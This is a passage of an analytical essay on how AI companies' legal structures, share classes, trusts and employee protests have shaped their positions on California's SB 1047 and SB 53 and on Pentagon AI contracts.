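Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the thresholds. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large system doing something trivial and none to a small one making critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

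Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, so he did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. His reasons did not match the industry's interests very well either, because if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the remedy is to cover more companies, which the start-ups would have strongly opposed.

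Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). The objection is fair, but the two criticisms can be consistent, because a threshold based on size may cover harmless uses and miss harmful ones.

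It is uncertain how much the companies' lobbying influenced Newsom. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he had warned in May against overregulating the industry. The amendments had not satisfied most of the industry. On 23 August a coalition of business groups conceded that legislators had dealt with perjury, but said that they had left "untenable liability risks" in place (CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Google and Meta). When Wiener tried again, his new bill left out the liability provisions.

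### SB 53 and the cost of endorsing it

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and other experts to recommend an approach, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill relied on transparency, requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a risk assessment before releasing a powerful new model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also kept protection for employees who report catastrophic risks. Encode (2025), a youth advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, traced that protection to a recommendation in the experts' report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

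| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases |
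| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

A committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 by a vote of 9 to 0 (Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025)), but legislators removed them before the final vote.

On 8 September, Anthropic (2025) became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. It wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed, and Amodei told KQED much the same. SB 53 required almost nothing new of such a company except some paperwork, though the company would no longer be free to stop those practices. SB 1047 would have added audits, a legal standard for a court to apply, and penalties a hundred times larger for a model that cost $1 billion to train. Endorsing SB 53 is therefore much weaker evidence of safety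 beliefs than supporting SB 1047 would have been. The endorsement helped Wiener's office, and the law also benefited Anthropic by holding its rivals to practices it already followed.

Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures. A company concerned about safety would have reason to want such a rule, but so would one that already makes these disclosures and wants its competitors to have to make them too.

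But the other companies faced the same low costs and were slower to support the bill. OpenAI and Google also published safety frameworks, and neither had endorsed the bill when Anthropic did, in the last week of the session. In August OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. That request fits OpenAI's 2024 argument for uniform rules, but OpenAI had just signed the European code, so the change would also have spared it most new duties. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the law as a path towards harmony with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI and Google declined to support a safety law that would have cost them almost nothing, which is mild evidence against safety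 beliefs at both companies.

Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ. In August 2024 Amodei told Newsom that any good law needed transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and as little collateral damage as possible. He warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 improves on that slightly, because the state can fine a company that breaks its own plan, but the company still writes the plan and can easily comply with a weak one. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said it would like better coverage of powerful models, more detail about tests, and power for regulators to update the rules. It did not list liability for catastrophes, which had been the core of its proposal fourteen months earlier.

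Perhaps Anthropic had concluded from the veto that liability could not pass, which would match Amodei's later account of its modest requests. That would explain why the company accepted SB 53, but it explains less well why it left liability off a list of future wishes, where asking for it would have had no downside.

Anthropic supported SB 53 for about a year. On 3 September 2026, the lawmakers behind the strongest state laws called the summer's AI incidents "a warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. Six weeks later, Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would have overridden SB 53, leaked.

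## Public-benefit structures and who controls them

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected that investors would one day press their companies to put profit ahead of safety. They gave OpenAI a controlling nonprofit and Anthropic a trust so that someone could refuse. If these structures work, safety beliefs can keep shaping a company's policy positions after it has grown rich or its founders have left. Otherwise, whether those beliefs shape its positions depends on who is running the company.

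### What Delaware law requires of a public benefit corporation

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions. A board can usually justify spending on safety by arguing that it protects the company's reputation, but it runs into legal trouble if it openly treats stockholders' returns as irrelevant. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence against eBay, a minority stockholder, partly to preserve the site's culture of community service. The judge struck down the defence, reasoning that people who choose a for-profit corporation accept the duties that come with it.

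Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013 for companies that want more room to consider interests besides those of their stockholders. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains to investors. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

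The statute sets no weights for the three considerations. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal conflict of interest, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Suppose a safety bill would cost a company $500 million a year and slightly reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The directors could support the bill, oppose it or stay silent, and a court would probably accept any of these choices.

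Only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Listing therefore made Anthropic's directors much easier to sue. At last spring's $965 billion valuation, 2% of the company was worth more than $19 billion. Now $2 million of stock is enough, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price, which a safety group with a rich donor could afford. But most stockholders who sue would probably want more profit, and a group that wanted more safety would still have to show that no sensible person could defend the board's decision.

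A company can also give up its public-benefit status fairly easily. Since 2020, Delaware has by default required only that the board propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form protects directors who already want restraint but does little to restrain others. Anthropic made a similar point when it announced its trust in September 2023, writing that the PBC form gave its board "legal latitude" to consider the public but did not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Its founders wanted some directors to be accountable to someone other than stockholders.

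### OpenAI before the crisis

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no stockholders. Donors pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own account they gave less than $140 million over the following years, far too little to train the largest models.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under its nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and many billions later.

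The nonprofit's board still governed everything, and its duty was to the mission. OpenAI told investors they would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft had no seat on the board. Probably few technology companies of that size had directors with less to fear from investors, at least in law.

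### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They did not need anyone else's permission to dismiss him. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details.

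Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. Some considered suing, but the directors had few legally enforceable duties to them. On Monday, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to run a new AI group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

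By the night of 21 November, Altman was returning. Most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), and only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Microsoft could not vote, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power and had contractual rights to use OpenAI's models and research. It could have continued the work under its own name if OpenAI's staff had joined it. The nonprofit would then have kept its mission and charter but only a few dozen employees.

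The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a valuation of around $86 billion, roughly three times OpenAI's valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, with him back in charge.

That gave employees a strong reason to sign, but it does not prove they signed for money. The board had dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why, and someone who cared only about the mission could have thought that wrecking OpenAI would leave AI to less careful developers. Microsoft's offer also made it unlikely that signers would end up unemployed. Since believers and self-interested employees would both have signed, the letter is strong evidence of employees' power but weak evidence of their motives.

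It is also unclear how far safety beliefs motivated the directors. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about AI safety had not prompted the decision. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which makes the breakdown in trust harder to separate from concerns about safety. According to *The New York Times*, Altman had also complained to her about a paper she co-wrote on costly signals, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot.

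The directors could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, whatever their reasons, but they could not make anybody work for his successor. Toner reportedly told the company's executives that letting it collapse could be consistent with its mission. She was probably right about the law, because the directors owed their duty to the mission. But by then collapse was the only alternative to reinstating the chief executive, and the directors were unwilling to choose it.

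This matters for policy positions as well as dismissals. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 nine months later, its new directors were as legally free as the old ones to put the mission first, but they knew what had happened to the previous board when it defied the staff, the investors and Microsoft together.

### OpenAI's recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees were among those who objected. More importantly, the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, and either could have gone to court to stop the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

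OpenAI finished restructuring its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation (PBC) on 28 October 2025, removing the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new PBC, slightly less than Microsoft's share. It also received the right to appoint and remove all of the PBC's directors.

The attorneys general attached conditions, the most unusual of which is that the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Under ordinary PBC law, directors must balance the two. The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which Stokel-Walker explains can stop the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. If OpenAI breaks these terms, a public official can act even if no stockholder does. None of the other four companies has accepted a legal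 obligation this strong.

This arrangement still depends on the people who apply it. Many directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of its public benefit corporation (PBC), so they supervise themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, thinks the settlement gives better protection than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware had asked the foundation to have at least two directors without a seat on the PBC's board within a year. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is one such director. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who attends the PBC's board meetings without a vote.

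The foundation also has a large financial interest of its own. At the $852 billion valuation investors gave OpenAI in the spring, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion. If OpenAI's shares rise, the foundation can pay for more medical research and other good works, so even a director with no personal stake might hesitate to damage the business.

Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether to release a model, after advice from an internal safety group. The committee has to step in to change that decision. The attorneys general's conditions cover how OpenAI develops and releases its models, not its lobbying, so OpenAI could oppose a safety bill without breaking them.

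### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was a PBC from its founding in 2021, and its first investment documents already provided for an early version of the trust. Its founders spent about two years revising the design with lawyers before Anthropic made it public. The company based its case on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people outside it. Unlike customers and employees, the general public cannot bargain with a company over the harm it might cause them, and Anthropic thought that AI might harm or benefit the public on an unprecedented scale.

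The trust has five seats for trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. A special share, called Class T, lets them elect and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the designers' account in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a plan for the trust to elect one of the board's five directors at first, rising to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of some major decisions. Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme events rather than ordinary business.

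#### Doubts about its power

Critics soon focused on one sentence in Anthropic's announcement, about "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company had a sensible reason to include them, because the trust was an experiment and trustees who cannot be corrected might do serious damage. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures.

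*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explained why the share of stock needed to abolish the trust mattered. If the threshold were two-thirds and a few investors held that much of the stock (these figures are invented), those investors could abolish the trust whenever they disliked its decisions. The trustees would know this and might never make a decision those investors disliked. If the threshold were 95%, abolishing the trust would be nearly impossible. Nobody outside the company could tell which case was closer to the truth.

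Three years later, outsiders still could not determine whether or how stockholders could override Anthropic's trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the charter in force before the share sale and found no way for stockholders to do so. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. It had also not published a separate voting agreement, which might limit whom the trustees can choose as directors. In late October, when Anthropic was already courting public investors, a *Wall Street Journal* article called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed. The article appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

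#### The board majority

The trust took nearly three years to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. It chose its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024. On 14 April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now held most of the board seats.

The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The trust had not filled his seat by early October, and under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks ties. So when Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, the trust's directors could not have outvoted him and his allies even if they had all disagreed with him.

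The trustees have changed as well. The first five included Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's foundation, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND. One seat is now empty, and the four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a specialist in national security; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. All four are distinguished, but none built a career on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

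The trust can only preserve a safety belief if its members hold one. The directors they choose matter at least as much. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell worked in the first Trump White House. Narasimhan has spent his career in an industry that must prove its products safe to a regulator before selling them. That experience could make him readier than most executives to accept the same requirement for AI, or it could make him warier because he knows how expensive it is.

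### The share classes

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and sold its shares in November. They began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the $83 that the first buyers had paid (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

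The prospectus describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote together | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company formed by seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for three of the seven directors | No |
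| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes the other four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders needed Class F because they own so little of Anthropic. Amodei owns only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With Class F, the seven founders can win any general vote, no matter how many new shares the company sells.

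Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the seven founders use the Class F share. A majority of them decides how to vote the share. If there is no majority, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. So if four founders want a particular director, that director wins even if every public investor objects. But if the founders can't agree and 70% of Class A votes go to one candidate, so do 70% of the Class F votes, and the public in effect decides. The share expires once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days.

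The group can remove a founder who quits, sells too many shares or gives cause for dismissal. It excludes Ben Mann, whom Anthropic calls a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

Class F shares are not much evidence of safety beliefs, because founders may want to keep control for any reason. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, by the finance professor Jay Ritter's count. Such control lets founders act on their beliefs, whether or not those concern safety. Mark Zuckerberg has had it at Meta for years. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Meta resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them. In that case,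 ordinary investors asked for more safety, and the founder's votes let the company ignore them.

### Who could overrule the trust

Public investors can't outvote the founders, so they can't overrule the trust without the founders' support. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting stock. A few large investors therefore can't abolish the trust on their own, at least while Class F lasts.

On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders, by contrast, can overrule the trust if the employees join them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the employees' Class E stock as carrying a vote on specified protections, which fits that reading. Founders who wanted to remove the trustees would therefore have to persuade the employees first.

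This could be a good safeguard. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated mission, and they know more than any outsider about what it is building. But they also own a lot of stock. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. They still hold the rest. If the trust's directors blocked a very profitable model that the founders wanted to release, the employees would be voting on their own wealth. A roughly similar coalition of founders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave. At Anthropic, they would not need to make that threat because they could vote.

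The trust also has power over the founders. Once it fills its empty seat, its four directors will be a majority of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. They could also refuse to propose giving up PBC status, a change that the founders' votes might otherwise be enough to approve under Delaware's default rule. The founders still elect three directors, and Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, chairs the board. She also sits on the committee that deals with nominations, which Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve for independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

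Smaller decisions may never reach any of these people. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. He called the trust "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people.

If the trustees dismissed Amodei, they would face the same practical difficulties that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. Employees could resign, and Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, could make a new chief executive's job difficult without casting a vote. The trustees would have one advantage, because they could study what happened at OpenAI and explain their decision to the staff beforehand.

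The balance of power will shift when the founders leave. KSL reports that once Class F expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Class T does not expire, so the trustees would then be the most powerful people in the company. Even if someone uncommitted to the mission gained control of their share, the charter would still require directors to respect the public benefit.

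### The founders' pledge

The seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charitable causes. Amodei mentioned the pledge in his January essay, and the prospectus repeats it. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth almost $20 billion, so each founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. Together, the seven would give more than $110 billion.

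If the founders keep the pledge, it weakens the simplest version of the interest account, in which they shape policy to enrich themselves. Few people who cared only about money would promise to give most of it away. But a founder with $4 billion left would not have to live differently, and it is easier to pledge money while the shares are rising than to actually give it away.

The pledge also leaves the founders with a reason to want a high share price. A founder who hopes to fund malaria research with $16 billion won't want that sum to fall to $8 billion. That founder may be even less willing to accept a costly law than one who planned to keep the money, because the loss would seem to fall on the sick. The company itself has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of its stock, into a fund for public benefit, which creates the same incentive.

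Giving the shares away won't reduce the founders' control. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the deciding vote. Under the pledge, the founders would give up most of their wealth but keep their power, which should make it easier for them to act on their beliefs if they want to.

### xAI and DeepMind

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. A year after the change, one of Musk's lawyers was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in a lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

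When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, Musk kept control, no stockholder sued, and outsiders noticed no shift in the company's policy positions. The status seems to have put no pressure on Musk while it lasted. A founder with firm control can drop benefit corporation status when it becomes inconvenient.

DeepMind's founders sought protection after selling the company, when it is harder to get. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to an ethics board but never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent several years negotiating for more independence. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, they proposed a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind told its staff in 2021 that the attempt had failed. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind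 with its other main AI lab.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and probably most of the staff. They had far more bargaining power in January 2014, before signing, and could perhaps have got something legally binding then.

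If DeepMind had been independent, Demis Hassabis might have written his own letter about SB 1047 instead of leaving it to Google. But independence would not have guaranteed a different position, since OpenAI had no parent company and also opposed the bill.

### Whether any structure has changed a policy position

Showing that one of these structures changed a policy position would require a case in which the foundation, the trust or the directors they chose wanted something different from management and got it. No such case is public for any of the five companies, but one could have happened without outsiders knowing, because boards do not publish their minutes.

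A comparison is possible for SB 1047, because all five companies or their leaders took a side in the same summer.

| Company | Legal control in August 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nonprofit board with a duty to the mission | Opposed |
| Anthropic | PBC; the trust had elected one director | Guarded approval |
| Google | Ordinary corporation | Opposed |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation under its founder's control | Opposed |
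| xAI | Had given up benefit status by May | Musk: California should probably pass it |

A company's legal form is a poor predictor of these positions. The company with the strictest duty to a mission opposed the bill, while the owner of a company that had just dropped its public-benefit duty supported it. The beliefs of the person in charge are a somewhat better predictor, though Altman doesn't fit that theory well either.

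OpenAI also changed its position while its structure stayed the same. The nonprofit's board was in control both when Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency and when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. But the board's members had changed in between, and Toner and McCauley, who had ties to the AI safety community, had left. Their departure may have made it easier for OpenAI to oppose the bill, though nobody has shown that they would have prevented it from doing so.

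Anthropic's turn towards slower development doesn't seem to have come from the trust either. It happened while the trust's directors lacked a majority, and Amodei attributed it to the summer's incidents and AI's growing role in AI research. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, which surely includes a request to Congress. Under these rules, Anthropic's lobbyists did not need to show the trustees the draft bill that leaked in October.

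The structures could still protect a position that a leader has already chosen. Investors who think Amodei's calls for regulation are bad for business cannot vote him out. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that it might make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, "short-, medium-, or long-term", which will make it harder for them to complain later. An ordinary chief executive with a 2% stake would have to worry more about investors' objections. This protection is a plausible benefit of Class F, but it does not give the founders a reason to adopt a position in the first place.

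Ben & Jerry's is a clearer case from outside AI. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would keep authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, as the board had wanted, that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever seems unlikely to have taken that position unprompted. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the West Bank, and the board sued. The governance structure had changed the brand's public position, but Unilever still controlled where the ice cream was sold. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) name a risk in the governance of AI companies after the brand.

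The independent board had that influence because its contract specifically covered the brand's social mission. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a model and Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but neither group has authority over letters to legislators or draft bills. If Anthropic's trustees had to approve the company's federal proposals, for example, they would have had to decide in October whether to endorse a bill that overrode California's law.

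## Employees who object while staying

Employees have no formal say over what their company asks of a legislature. Staff at Anthropic hold some votes, but only on a few matters. Employees have influence because the company needs their work. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Voice includes asking an awkward question at a staff meeting, signing a petition or open letter, and going on strike.

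Hirschman thought exit and voice affected each other. Managers listen more to people who could leave, but if leaving is too easy, those who care most go early and few remain to complain. He noticed that Nigeria's railway stayed bad after lorries began to compete with it, because the customers who would have protested most sent their goods by road instead. Loyalty, his third term, makes people stay long enough to object.

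Many AI researchers can change jobs easily. Under Hirschman's theory, this should make their managers more likely to listen to them, but it should also tend to draw the most worried researchers to whichever company they trust most, leaving other companies with fewer critics.

### Where staff leverage comes from and what weakens it

Employees who object while staying get much of their leverage from being hard to replace. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that this is true of Google DeepMind's London researchers, partly because the technology changes so fast that a model may be obsolete before a new recruit has learned to work on it. DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has had no layoffs in years. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher, told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their models need continuous maintenance,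 though she did not think one was close.

Recruits who chose an employer for its mission add to this leverage, because they may leave if it stops being careful.

Pay gives employees reasons not to object. Technology companies give staff shares or options that typically vest over several years, so an employee who carries out a threat to resign gives up money. Shares also give employees a reason to dislike a costly safety law. Good pay is one reason unions are rare in the industry. According to Steinhorn, 3.7% of American workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to one, compared with about 10% in other industries.

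Contracts can also keep employees quiet. When Liguori resigned, she published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which forbids them from ever disparaging the company. She found no other leading AI company with so strict a clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration with such restrictions among the London staff. DeepMind is looking to amend the clause, including in existing contracts. Whistleblower protections such as those in SB 53 cover reports to the authorities about catastrophic risk, and would do little to protect an engineer who tells a newspaper that the company is lobbying for the wrong law.

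Employees may also fear for their careers, particularly when companies are laying people off and AI is taking over some of their work. And a company that hires for its mission may end up with staff who agree with its leader about what the mission requires. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at Anthropic were more "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to Dario Amodei and his mission, than people at other AI companies. A competitor's employee is not a reliable source on this, but the effect is plausible. Such a workforce would probably revolt if Anthropic abandoned safety, but would be slower to object if Amodei said a weak bill was the best way to achieve safety.

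### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

The technology industry's best-known successful employee protest took place at Google in 2018. Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, and several resigned. Google's managers resisted at first, then let the contract expire. The company also published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

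Google's managers gave way only as the protest grew, which is good evidence that employees changed what the company did. But Google gave up little revenue. The Next Web puts the contract's value at a few million dollars, and Alphabet's revenue that year was about $137 billion. The work also continued without Google. The Next Web reports that Palantir took it over, while *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Amazon and Microsoft.

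Google removed the pledge's passage on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". It had already won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract in 2022. The petitioners had obtained a published promise that nobody outside the company could enforce and that Google could delete without asking them.

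Google also made it harder for staff to organise another protest. A former employee who resigned over Maven said the company later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful military use of their models, and Anthropic was refusing. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" and also refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reports.

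By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed an open letter seeking limits on military AI (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). Two days later, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and by 10 March the combined total was nearly 900. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified that signers were current employees but let them withhold their names from the public. More than 100 of Google's AI staff sent Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, a separate letter with similar demands (The Decoder).

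The letter argued that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." This is true if each company would prefer to refuse the contract as long as the other did too. Each then needs only an assurance about the other, which a public letter with hundreds of names might help to provide. But if each company would most like to accept the contract while its rival refuses, knowing that the rival will refuse makes accepting more attractive. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In either case, employees could use the letter to show what they wanted but could not commit their companies to it.

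OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, about a day after the letter appeared and hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, although Sam Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits. After a backlash from employees and customers, Altman said within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and that the company was amending it.

The new terms, described in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), barred the intentional use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. They also restricted the use of location records and other data bought from commercial sources, and excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies unless OpenAI agreed to a further change. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, called the surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous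 weapons.

Staff probably contributed to these changes, and they got part of one of their two demands. But Anthropic's chatbot had reached the top of Apple's App Store while customers were protesting, so even a company that cared only about sales had reason to renegotiate.

Google's employees achieved less. In April, more than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Google signed a classified contract at 4 p.m. on 27 April, while its researchers were protesting (Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026)). The contract allows Google's AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". It states that the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune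 that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Objections from senior employees also had little effect. In March, Dean and more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, in a personal capacity, a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

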